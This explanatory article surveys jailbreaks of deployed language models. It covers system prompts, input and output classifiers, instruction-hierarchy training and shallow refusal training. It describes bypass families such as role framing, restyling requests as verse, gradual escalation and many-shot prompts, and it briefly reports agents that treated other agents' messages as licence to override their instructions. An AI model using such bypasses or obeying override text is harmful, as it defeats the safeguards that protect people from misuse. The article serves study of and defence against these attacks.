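# Jailbreaks of deployed language models: system prompts, output classifiers and the case that outer safeguards are brittle

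## What surrounds a deployed model, and what counts as a jailbreak

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text before it. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, train these models on enormous collections of writing. The models learn things, such as how software breaks or how pathogens spread, that most people want to know for good reasons but a few could use to do harm. Providers therefore prohibit some kinds of help and build safeguards to enforce the prohibition. A jailbreak is a way of getting prohibited help from a model despite those safeguards.

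Members of the public rarely deal with a bare model, though people usually speak of jailbreaking "a model". They use a deployed system, meaning the model together with everything the provider runs around it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that two of the company's products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards and provided Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A claim about how hard it is to get "the model" to help with a cyberattack could easily be true of one product and false of the other.

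Some safeguards sit in the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to text. The main one is refusal training. According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, developers usually train the model to imitate examples of good refusals and then reward it for replies that human or AI raters prefer. Other safeguards sit above the model and leave its weights unchanged. They include the system prompt, classifiers and account monitoring. Large laboratories now use both kinds together, which *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) and much of the industry call defence in depth.

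### The path of a request

Suppose one user of a chat product wants help finding a bug in an ordinary program, and another wants help writing ransomware, which Anthropic lists among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should always block.

Each request comes from an account, and the provider can act on what it knows about that account before considering the request's wording. It may verify identities or reserve some capabilities for approved customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a finer control on the company's Astra model, which refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Our two users have ordinary accounts, so both requests pass these checks.

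The product then attaches a system prompt, a set of instructions that the provider or a developer places before the user's text. It might instruct the model to be brief, to stick to programming questions, or to decline anything involving malicious software. The model receives these instructions and the user's words as one run of text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, attributes many weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. A system prompt can instruct the model to refuse, but it cannot block anything by itself.

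An input classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller than the deployed one, that reads the user's text and scores how likely the request is to be prohibited. The application compares the score with a threshold and acts on the result. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a classifier that anyone can download, lists the possible actions: the application may let the request through, block it, send it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, log it, or pass it to a human reviewer. A consumer chatbot and a research environment may set different thresholds and so treat the same score differently. When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

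The ransomware request, if stated plainly, should score high and be blocked at this stage. The debugging request should score low, but it may well be flagged too, because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this zone the safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but interrupts more programmers doing harmless work. When Anthropic trained an improved classifier in June 2026, it acknowledged that the new version would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

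If the input classifier misses the ransomware request, perhaps because the user has disguised its purpose, the request reaches the model, which may still decline because of its refusal training. Some providers also run a linear probe at this stage, a very small classifier whose input is the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing a reply. Probes take little compute, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that they can sometimes detect a problem when both the request and the reply look innocent. A probe uses the model's activations but doesn't change its weights, so it still counts as a safeguard above the model.

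The output classifier comes next. It scores the reply and can cut it off partway through. Many systems give this classifier the conversation as well as the reply, which makes it an exchange classifier. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) points out that the same guard model can pass a prompt as safe when it reads the prompt alone but flag it correctly when it reads the prompt with the answer. A disguised request for ransomware may look like a question about file handling, while the resulting program looks much more like ransomware.

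Monitoring begins after the reply has gone out. Automated systems, and sometimes people, search stored conversations for misuse that the live checks missed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company requires 30 days of data retention for that model to study and counter jailbreaks. Monitoring comes too late to withhold the answer our second user obtained, but the provider can still close the account and use what it finds as examples for the next version of the classifiers.

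Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the middle of this path as a formula. For a prompt *P*, the user receives

Filter(LLM(Filter(*P*)))

where the inner filter screens the prompt, LLM is the language model, and the outer filter screens the reply. On their definition an attack succeeds only if the prompt passes the inner filter, the reply passes the outer one, and a judge finds that what comes out really serves the harmful goal. They complain, with reason, that earlier studies mostly attacked the LLM term alone and ignored the filters. The formula leaves out the account and the later monitoring, which matter most to an attacker who needs many answers over several days.

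### The boundaries of the term

Providers and standards bodies define a jailbreak in roughly compatible ways. NIST calls it a direct prompting attack, meaning that the attacker is the system's main user, and says it is intended to get around restrictions on the model's output. In a post about its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic describes jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. But the survey *SoK* (2025) finds that researchers' definitions, assumptions about the attacker and criteria for success vary widely, and much of the difficulty comes from the word "safeguards", which covers several quite different obstacles.

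A user can talk the model out of a refusal, which is a prompt-level bypass, or get text past a classifier, which is a classifier-level bypass. In a system with both kinds of safeguard, someone can achieve a prompt-level bypass and still receive nothing dangerous, because the output classifier blocks the reply. Anthropic relied on this distinction in June 2026 when, as SecurityWeek reported, it rejected one claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, arguing that coaxing the model past conversational refusals did not defeat the core safeguards.

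The word "jailbreak" is often used for several related things. The closest is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The user is typically the victim of prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user wants the prohibited result. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains hidden instructions to do something else. The terms are still disputed. NIST uses "direct prompt injection" for a user's own attempts to override the system prompt and "indirect" for the hidden kind. In a 2024 blog note, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the software developer Simon Willison objected that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy wrongly classified jailbreaking as prompt injection. From here on, "prompt injection" means only the hidden kind.

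Getting a model to reveal its system prompt is a separate issue. A company may regard its prompt as a trade secret, and NIST classifies stealing one as a privacy breach, but the text of a system prompt doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not try to stop Claude from revealing them.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new examples, and it can remove refusals completely. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough. The result resembles that of a jailbreak, but the person has changed the model's weights instead of finding a way to use the model as it is. Safeguards that inspect prompts don't prevent that change.

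Some harm comes from uses that no safeguard was meant to stop. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud without malware, cheating in games or web scraping. Anthropic handles some such activities with separate classifiers and does not consider others harmful. Anthropic also intends to allow much of the searching for software flaws that other available tools could find anyway. Someone who uses this permitted help to commit a crime has misused the model but not jailbroken it.

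Conversely, a user may get past a classifier and obtain help that the provider considers almost certainly harmless and blocked only as a safety margin. Anthropic calls this a "minor" jailbreak. The system was supposed to block the reply, so it fits the definition, but awkwardly, because nobody objected to the help itself. A dispute over how serious a jailbreak is can depend on this distinction, as one over Fable 5 did.

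### Three kinds of access

Both users so far have been typing into a finished chat product. A developer who builds an application through the provider's programming interface (API) has more control, and a person with a copy of the weights has even more.

| Safeguard | Chat user | Developer using the API | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Apply | Apply | None on the person's own machine |
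| System prompt | Someone else writes it | The developer writes it | The holder writes it or omits it |
| Provider's classifiers | Apply | Usually apply | Absent |
| Refusal training | Applies | Applies | Present at first; the holder can remove it |
| Provider's monitoring | Applies | Usually applies | Absent |

The system prompt is hardly a safeguard against the developer, who can leave it empty, but the provider's classifiers stay in place. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation to plan for classifier refusals when they build on Fable 5, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. The handling can differ between products. When OpenAI's monitor for unauthorized actions by Astra pauses a task, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, whereas a task running through the API stops. Some providers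 also let customers fine-tune a model through an API. NIST counts that as a form of control over the model, although the provider keeps the weights and can screen the training examples.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights and run it themselves. They face only the safeguards the developer trained into the model, and even those can be removed. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reports real progress in the safeguards of closed models and much less where attackers can manipulate the weights directly, which is unsurprising, as he says. This difference concerns people who have the weights. If a company surrounds an open-weight model with classifiers and sells access to it, its customers are in the same position as any other chat user.

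### How to count failures

The most common measure is the attack success rate. Xin and colleagues take a list of harmful goals and compute the share for which the attack gets a reply that a judge model rates harmful. Other researchers divide by the number of attempts, which can give a very different figure for the same events. Readers also need to know whether the testers left the classifiers on.

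A false positive is a harmless request or reply that a classifier blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones it blocks. To measure this rate, Xin and colleagues paired each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless prompt on the same topic. Even a low rate matters because prohibited requests are rare. If one request in 10,000 is prohibited and a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, then in a million requests it will block about 10,000 harmless ones and at most 100 prohibited ones. Figures from live products are harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's early finding that at least 95% of Fable 5 sessions ran without a switch to the older model. The remaining sessions, at most 5%, include both mistaken and correct blocks, so their share is not a false positive rate.

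A universal jailbreak is one method that works on most prohibited requests in a domain. Davies compares it to a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information over many exchanges with the model, and contrasts it with a chatbot that once said something toxic. A claim of universality has to name the domain, because with one model his team needed about five hours to break the safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Studies also define "universal" differently. NIST calls an attack universal if it works across a range of separate queries, while Anthropic reserves the word for a method that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours.

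A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a harmful project requires answers to ten prohibited questions. Tester A writes 50 different prompts for each question, and only one of the 500 succeeds. The attack success rate is 0.2% by attempts and 10% by questions. Tester B applies one method once to each question and gets eight answers, a rate of 80% on either count. Both can truthfully say they have jailbroken the system, but Tester A has only one of the ten answers and must start a new search for the next. If each of Tester B's tries has an independent 80% chance of success, three tries per question raise the chance of answering any one question to 99.2%, and the chance of answering all ten to about 92%. Real tries are seldom independent, and repeated tries give the provider's monitoring more to detect.

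## The system prompt as a safeguard, and what happens when it is removed

The easiest way to make a chatbot refuse requests for malware is to tell it to in the system prompt. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model and can change the instruction quickly. But the model receives the instruction and the user's message as one sequence of text. The instruction can therefore make a refusal more likely but can't guarantee it, since other text in the sequence, including the user's message, can lower that likelihood.

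"Getting past the system prompt" can mean three things. Whoever runs the model may have left the prompt out, a user may have obtained its text (disclosure), or later text may have overridden it, so that the model received the prompt but didn't follow it. An attacker gains something different in each case, and one of them often gives no help with prohibited requests.

### What a safety prompt changes

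A system prompt that warns a model against harmful requests might help the model recognise harm, or the model might already recognise harm and the prompt might just make it readier to refuse. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested these explanations in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*. They generated 100 pairs of questions, one harmful and one harmless, with each pair built around the same verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They put the questions to eight small open-weight chat models, with and without safety prompts, and recorded each model's activations at the end of the input.

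Even without a safety prompt, a straight line through a plot of the activations separated most of the harmful questions from the harmless ones. Adding a safety prompt moved both groups in similar directions, towards the region where the model tends to refuse, but did not noticeably improve the separation. This suggests that safety prompts work on these models mainly by making them more likely to refuse, rather than by helping them recognise harmful questions.

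Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, reached a similar conclusion by looking only at replies. They wrote 72 system prompts. Some put refusing first, others put answering or asking for clarification first, and the wording ranged from vague to very explicit. They tried these on 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, while keeping the users' requests fixed. For the analysis they borrowed signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

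*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A higher *d′* means that the model's refusals separate unsafe from safe requests better. A lower *c* means that the model refuses more readily, whatever the request.

The system prompts mostly affected *c*. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that put refusing first, where *c* averaged 0.302, than under prompts that put answering first, where it averaged 0.553. Once the other factors were accounted for, the kind of prompt explained about 29% of the remaining variation in *c* but only 8% of that in *d′*. More explicit instructions also lowered *c* but had no reliable effect on *d′*.

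For a model with a *d′* of 2.37, which is about the average, moving *c* from 0.553 to 0.302 raises the share of unsafe requests it refuses from about 74% to 81%, and the share of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. Changing the model can have a much larger effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth estimated a *d′* of 3.02 for the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B and 0.98 for a version of Llama 70B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. If each were set to refuse 5% of safe requests, their formula implies that Gemma would refuse about 92% of unsafe ones and the Llama version about 25%.

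The three most advanced models were each tested on only 28 to 30 of the requests used in this analysis because of the cost. A language model labelled the replies, and a human rater agreed with 72 of 105 labels, with better agreement on refusals. The ten open-weight models were tested on all 850 requests and showed the same pattern, so the direction of the result seems fairly reliable, but its exact size does not.

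Writing a stricter system prompt is therefore similar to widening the safety margin of a classifier, as Anthropic does. Both block more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Zheng and colleagues found an exception. They replaced the words of a safety prompt with strings of numbers, which they tuned to push harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. On a separate set of harmful requests, compliance fell from 10.3% with the ordinary wording to 1.4%. A prefix can therefore do more than shift all requests towards or away from refusal, but this one consisted of numbers produced by a form of training, not words a developer could type.

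### When the prompt is absent

People who run an open-weight model, and developers who use an API, can avoid the system prompt that a provider wrote for its own chat product without having to trick the model. They still get the model's trained behaviour, but without any refusals that the prompt added. How much this helps an attacker depends on how many of the refusals were due to the prompt.

The early evidence shows how widely this varies. Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, had an official safety prompt. Zheng and colleagues compared their eight models with and without it, taking 20 replies to each question. Five of the models show the range:

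| Model | Complied with harmful questions, no prompt | The same, with Llama 2's prompt | Refused harmless questions, no prompt | The same, with Llama 2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-2-chat | 0% | 0% | 4% | 21% |
| codellama-instruct | 4% | 1% | 6% | 20% |
| orca-2 | 54% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| mistral-instruct-v0.1 | 65% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| openchat-3.5 | 67% | 12% | 0% | 2% |

Meta had trained the first two models heavily to refuse. Llama-2-chat answered no harmful questions even without the system prompt, and adding the prompt made it refuse five times as many harmless ones, which is a good reason to run the model without it. The other three models had much weaker safety training, and most of their refusals of harmful questions depended on the prompt. Removing it from openchat-3.5 raised the share of harmful questions the model answered from 12% to 67%.

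The questions were undisguised, so the zeros for llama-2-chat do not mean that it would resist a jailbreak. The wording of the system prompt also mattered a good deal. With a shortened version, mistral-instruct-v0.1 complied with 55% of the harmful questions, not much less than the 65% with no system prompt.

Safety prompts are still unreliable on more recent models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests four models that take images as well as text, without a system prompt and with each of two safety prompts. The safety prompts brought limited and inconsistent gains, and several models still refused few of the harmful requests. Under one of the prompts, Qwen3-VL refused 43.7% of the harmless questions in one test set.

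When an API customer leaves the system prompt empty, the other safeguards stay in place. OpenAI also now separates its own system message from a developer message that ranks below it, so it can in principle keep some instructions above whatever the developer writes. Someone running the weights on their own hardware can omit both messages.

### When later text overrides it

Overriding a system prompt requires no special access, since any user can type a message that conflicts with it. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) attributes this problem to models often giving a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. It compares this to a computer that runs every instruction with the full privileges of its operating system.

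Their remedy was to train the model to give priority to the system prompt, then the user, then anything from a web page or another tool. A lower-ranking instruction may be compatible with the higher ones, as when a user asks a car-sales bot to speak Spanish, or may conflict with them, as when the user tells the bot to sell a car for $1.

To train the model on compatible instructions, Wallace and colleagues split a request, such as writing a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed them at different levels. They then trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if no sensible answer remained.

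"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the system prompt ahead of conflicting user instructions. The training raised robustness by up to 63% on the kinds of attack it covered and by up to 34% on kinds deliberately left out, including jailbreaks. Stating the order of priority in a system prompt instead worked much less well. The trained model refused more harmless messages that looked like attacks, and the researchers expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

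The system prompt is only partly an outer safeguard, because its text sits outside the model's weights but much of its effect comes from the model's training. In an operating system, the processor checks a program's privileges and blocks forbidden operations, whereas training a model to prioritise some text over other text only makes it more likely to do so. Developers have to test how strong that tendency is.

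Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether models follow the system prompt when the user contradicts it. They put one formatting rule in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message, such as a demand for at least ten sentences and another for fewer than five. They created 1,200 conflicts from 100 writing tasks and six pairs of rules, with each rule in a pair taking a turn in the system prompt. Six models from 2024 followed a single rule 75% to 91% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the rules conflicted, the models followed only the system prompt's rule in 9.6% to 45.8% of cases on average. The two OpenAI models did best. The models also tended to favor certain options, such as lowercase text, regardless of which rule had priority.

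A model may well treat a safety rule more seriously than a rule about essay length, since breaking a length rule harms nobody. But the result still counts against the assumption that an instruction automatically has authority because it is in the system prompt.

Newer models have scored higher on a newer benchmark, although the two benchmarks are too different for their scores to measure progress since 2024. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 499 cases in which a user's request conflicts with the system prompt. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. Among the 12 configurations reported in most detail, GPT 5.4 scored highest at 98.3% and a version of Qwen 3 scored lowest at 60.4%. On a set of direct conflicts, a more strongly worded system prompt, which included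 an instruction to ignore override attempts, raised the average from 78.3% to 93.2%. The test conflicts come from fixed templates and each contains a single user message, whereas a real attacker can read the reply and try something else.

A before-and-after comparison on one model is more informative. At OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the ideal behaviour as a rule about sets. Begin with every possible reply, called *B*₀. Go through the messages from the highest rank to the lowest, and let *Cᵢ* be the replies that satisfy the instructions at level *i*. Then

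*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ* if any reply satisfies both, and otherwise *Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁.

Each instruction narrows the set of permissible replies, and the model ignores any instruction that would leave none. Guo and colleagues train the model by rewarding replies that agree with this rule, but the model does not run the rule as a procedure. The training tasks are simple enough for a short program to mark, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a particular word. During training, a second model keeps looking for messages that make the first one fail, so the conflicts get harder as the first model improves.

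After GPT-5-Mini was trained this way, its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score against human testers who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour on OpenAI's own evaluations fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, although the training tasks had included no jailbreaks. The side effects were modest. When its chat answers were compared with those of o1, an older model, GPT-5-Mini's win rate fell from 71% to 66%.

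This is strong evidence that priority training helps, but human testers still succeeded nearly 12% of the time, which is a lot if an attacker can keep trying. The drop in unsafe behaviour was measured on a model that had been given the safety policy, so it is little evidence of how a model would behave if someone ran it without one.

Part of the remaining weakness may come from how models keep track of who is speaking. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers looked inside models for signs of whether they treated a passage as the system's text, the user's or a tool's. Text that merely sounded like one of these roles could be treated as belonging to it. Something similar can happen between AI agents, which are models that work on tasks with some independence. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) recounts an incident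 in which some agents took other agents' messages as authorisation to override their system instructions.

Better priority training also can't help when the model fails to detect a conflict between instructions. Suppose the system prompt forbids help with ransomware and a user asks for a file-handling program without saying what it is for. Even a perfectly obedient model will write the program if it doesn't recognize the purpose, because it detects no conflict with the system prompt.

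An attacker who overrides a system prompt gets a model that behaves, for that reply, roughly as if the prompt were missing. If the prompt only kept a shoe shop's chatbot on topic, the attacker now has a general chatbot with its refusal training intact. But if the prompt was the main thing stopping harmful answers, as it was for openchat-3.5, overriding it removes most of the protection against them.

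### When a user obtains the text

A system prompt stays in force after a user discovers what it says. A user who learns that a chatbot has instructions not to discuss malware still has to get it to discuss malware. If the developer told the model to keep its prompt confidential, the user has overridden that instruction, but the others may not be as easy to override.

Anthropic, which publishes its own prompts, goes further and leaves system prompt disclosure out of its scale for rating jailbreaks because it doesn't consider disclosure a cybersecurity risk. The company lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and later monitoring as its safeguards against misuse of Fable 5, but not the system prompt. Publishing a prompt adds little risk if no dangerous capability depends on keeping it secret.

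That reasoning does not cover every developer. Wallace and colleagues note that system prompts may contain passwords and other private information. A user who extracts a password can do damage without getting any prohibited help from the model. Telling the model to guard the password is a poor defence. GPT-5-Mini resisted 99% of the attacks in one public set of password-extraction attempts, even before Guo and colleagues trained it further, but an attacker may be able to make hundreds of attempts and needs only one to succeed. The sensible fix is to keep the password out of the prompt and let ordinary software handle it.

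A prompt that describes the other safeguards is a harder case, because leaking it could save an attacker some time. Shortly after the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator published what he claimed was its internal system prompt. According to SecurityWeek, the text covered the model's personality and tone, its safety classifiers, its refusal logic and what happens when the system switches to another model. Wallace and colleagues also warn that knowing a prompt can help with other attacks.

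How much a system prompt helps an attacker depends on what it reveals. The existence of Fable 5's classifiers was already public, so a general description of them adds little. A prompt that listed the exact phrases a filter looks for would help much more, because it would show the attacker what to avoid. Even so, a separate classifier keeps running after an attacker has read its description.

### What system prompts do well

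In *IH-Benchmark*, compliance with the system prompt varied widely by the kind of instruction. On average, the models that McCauley and colleagues tested stayed within a permitted topic 97.1% of the time and obeyed a rule against disparagement 96.4% of the time, even when the user pressed them to break the rule. They complied only 53.2% of the time when the system prompt forbade them to use any of their tools, such as functions that look up or change records.

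System prompts can also change how a model replies. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, prompts that put clarification first raised the share of replies asking for more information from 32.3% to 47.4%. A developer who wants a cautious assistant that checks what people mean can get a fair way towards one by asking for it in the system prompt.

System prompts work well enough for controlling scope and tone because an occasional lapse does little harm. A shoe shop will probably tolerate a chatbot that goes off topic in three conversations out of a hundred. An occasional lapse matters more when a capability could help someone build a weapon, because a person who wants that help will ask again after every refusal. A developer who wants a model to call no tools can leave them disconnected instead of relying on the model to obey a rule.

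## Prompt-level jailbreaks: why refusal training gives way

A model's knowledge of how malware works is spread through its weights, so developers can't disconnect it as they could a tool. To keep that knowledge from people who would misuse it, they rely first on refusal training, which can work very well against plain requests. Llama-2-chat answered none of the harmful questions that Zheng and colleagues asked it, even without a system prompt.

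A prompt-level jailbreak gets help the model would otherwise refuse by changing the form of the request or the point in the conversation at which it is made. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons this works as insufficiently understood and treats the best-known explanation as a hypothesis.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

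That explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, and it has two parts.

The first part, competing objectives, concerns conflicts between the things a chat model is trained to do. Developers train it to predict text (pretraining), to follow instructions, and to refuse prohibited requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but a user can write a request that makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or writing something very unlike ordinary text. The model's training to predict text and follow instructions then makes a refusal less likely, and sometimes prevents it. To check that the conflict itself mattered, Wei and colleagues added instructions that interfered with refusal, and GPT-4 gave prohibited answers. It gave none when they reversed those instructions.

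Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers far more varied text than safety training does. A model learns to read languages, encodings and genres that the developers' examples of refusals never included, so it can follow a request in one of these forms without having learned to refuse it in that form.

If both ideas are right, making models larger won't solve the problem. The objectives conflict because of what training rewards, and scale doesn't change that. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because safety training has to cover every new kind of text that a model can handle. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

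The researchers tested the two ideas by using them to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks drew on-topic answers to more than 96% of the harmful prompts tried, and succeeded on all 32 prompts in a set based on the companies' own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). This is good evidence that the ideas help people find bypasses, but weaker evidence that they correctly explain why bypasses work. The ideas are also so broad that it is hard to think of a jailbreak that wouldn't fit one of them after the fact.

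### Refusals that depend on the opening words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a model's reply, a narrower claim that is easier to test.

Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with one of two stock refusal phrases. They then took the base version, which had no safety training, and started its replies with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and for the base version of Gemma-7B it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models already tended to keep refusing once a reply began with a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its visible effect by teaching the model to begin with one.

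To see whether it had done so, they compared each safety-trained model with its base version, token by token, along the text of harmful answers. The measure was

*D*ₖₗ( π_aligned(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) ‖ π_base(· | *x*, *y*₍<ₖ₎) )

where *x* is the request, *y*₍<ₖ₎ is the harmful answer up to but not including token *k*, and each π gives a model's probabilities for the next token. *D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

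The cause may simply be that the model gets little practice at stopping once it has started to help. People who write example refusals don't write ones that begin by helping and then stop. Later training scores the model's own replies, and if those nearly always open with a refusal, they almost never include a bad start to recover from.

If this account is right, any change to the opening of a reply should weaken the refusal. Qi and colleagues observed this effect when they began safety-trained models' replies with tokens from a harmful answer. As they supplied more tokens, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. The same weakness may help explain why a little fine-tuning can remove refusals.

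*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations distinguish harmful text more clearly as the reply gets longer. If researchers take one of the special markers that normally open the model's turn and insert it partway through a reply, the signal is strong at that marker and much weaker at the ordinary words. So even if safety training acts mainly on the opening of a reply, the model may still detect harmful text later on but make little use of that information when predicting the next word.

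### Families of bypass

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, sorted jailbreak techniques into seven families by mechanism, after 48 students each spent two hours attacking a small Italian model. Any such sorting is rough because people often combine techniques. Grouping techniques by the weakness they rely on is more useful for explaining why refusals fail.

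Some bypasses reframe a request or assign the model a role, using a purpose, story or character to make an answer seem legitimate. They work mostly because of competing objectives. There are good reasons for models to help novelists and researchers, and a rule against every such request would make them much less useful.

Other bypasses keep the request but change its style or language. They rely on mismatched generalisation, which means they succeed if the model can still work out the meaning but its refusal training doesn't carry over to the new form.

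Gradual escalation spreads a harmful request over several turns, so no single message needs to look alarming. The model predicts each answer from the conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, and a refusal would break with the pattern it has helped to set. Giarrusso and colleagues point out that labels based on harmful content provide little warning midway through such a conversation, when the content is still innocuous.

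A single long prompt can weaken a model's refusals by including many examples of a model complying with harmful requests. Language models learn tasks from examples in the prompt, and this normally useful ability can lead them to continue the pattern instead of refusing.

In automated search, a program tries many variations of a prompt and keeps those that work. It can exploit any of these weaknesses, though Qi and colleagues note that many searches target only the opening of the reply. Some searches produce near-nonsense strings that a simple filter for improbable text can catch. Others use a language model to write fluent messages, which don't contain the improbable text that such a filter detects.

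### Requests rewritten as poetry

If refusal depends on the style of a request, rewriting harmful requests in another style with the same meaning should get more of them answered. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested this on 25 models from nine providers by rewriting harmful requests as verse.

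The researchers ran two experiments. In the smaller one, they wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, each ending in a harmful request. In the larger one, they had the language model DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse. Each model tested received the prose and verse versions once each, with no follow-up. Three language models, in some cases including ones being tested, judged by majority vote whether each reply was unsafe.

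| Model | 1,200 requests in prose | The same requests in verse | 20 hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 8.8% | 76.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.1% | 43.4% | 70% |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | 34.4% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 9.7% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 10% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% | 62% |

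The larger experiment is more informative because it compares the same requests in prose and verse. The hand-written poems have no published prose baseline, and with only 20 of them, each poem counts for five percentage points. The rise in unsafe replies from 8.1% for prose to 43.1% for verse strongly supports mismatched generalisation. But the title's "universal" is too strong, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe replies to verse than to prose, and GPT-5 nano gave none to the hand-written poems.

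Bisconti and colleagues also noticed that smaller models sometimes refused more often. Attacks written in verse succeeded 1.5% of the time against GPT-5 nano, 3.7% against GPT-5 mini and 6.1% against GPT-5. Perhaps the smaller models couldn't decode the metaphors, which is roughly what Wei and colleagues would predict. But OpenAI's two open-weight models show the opposite pattern, with success rates of 23.3% for the smaller and 8.9% for the larger, so size explains at most part of the difference.

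The scores call for some caution because all three judges were also among the models tested, and they were instructed to count engaging compliantly with a harmful request as unsafe, even if the reply was not very useful. Human raters checked 600 of the replies, though, and largely agreed with the judges. The paper also contains slips, such as giving the Claude models' range on the hand-written poems as 45–55% in the text but 10–45% in the table.

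The Indian Express reported that researchers had used poetry to trick 31 AI systems, but the poetry study tested 25. The larger figure matches a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), which tested 31 models on requests rewritten in five other styles, including bureaucratic language and theological debate, but not in poetry. The models gave unsafe replies to 3.84% of the original requests and about 55% of the rewritten ones. For the rewritten requests, the rate ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

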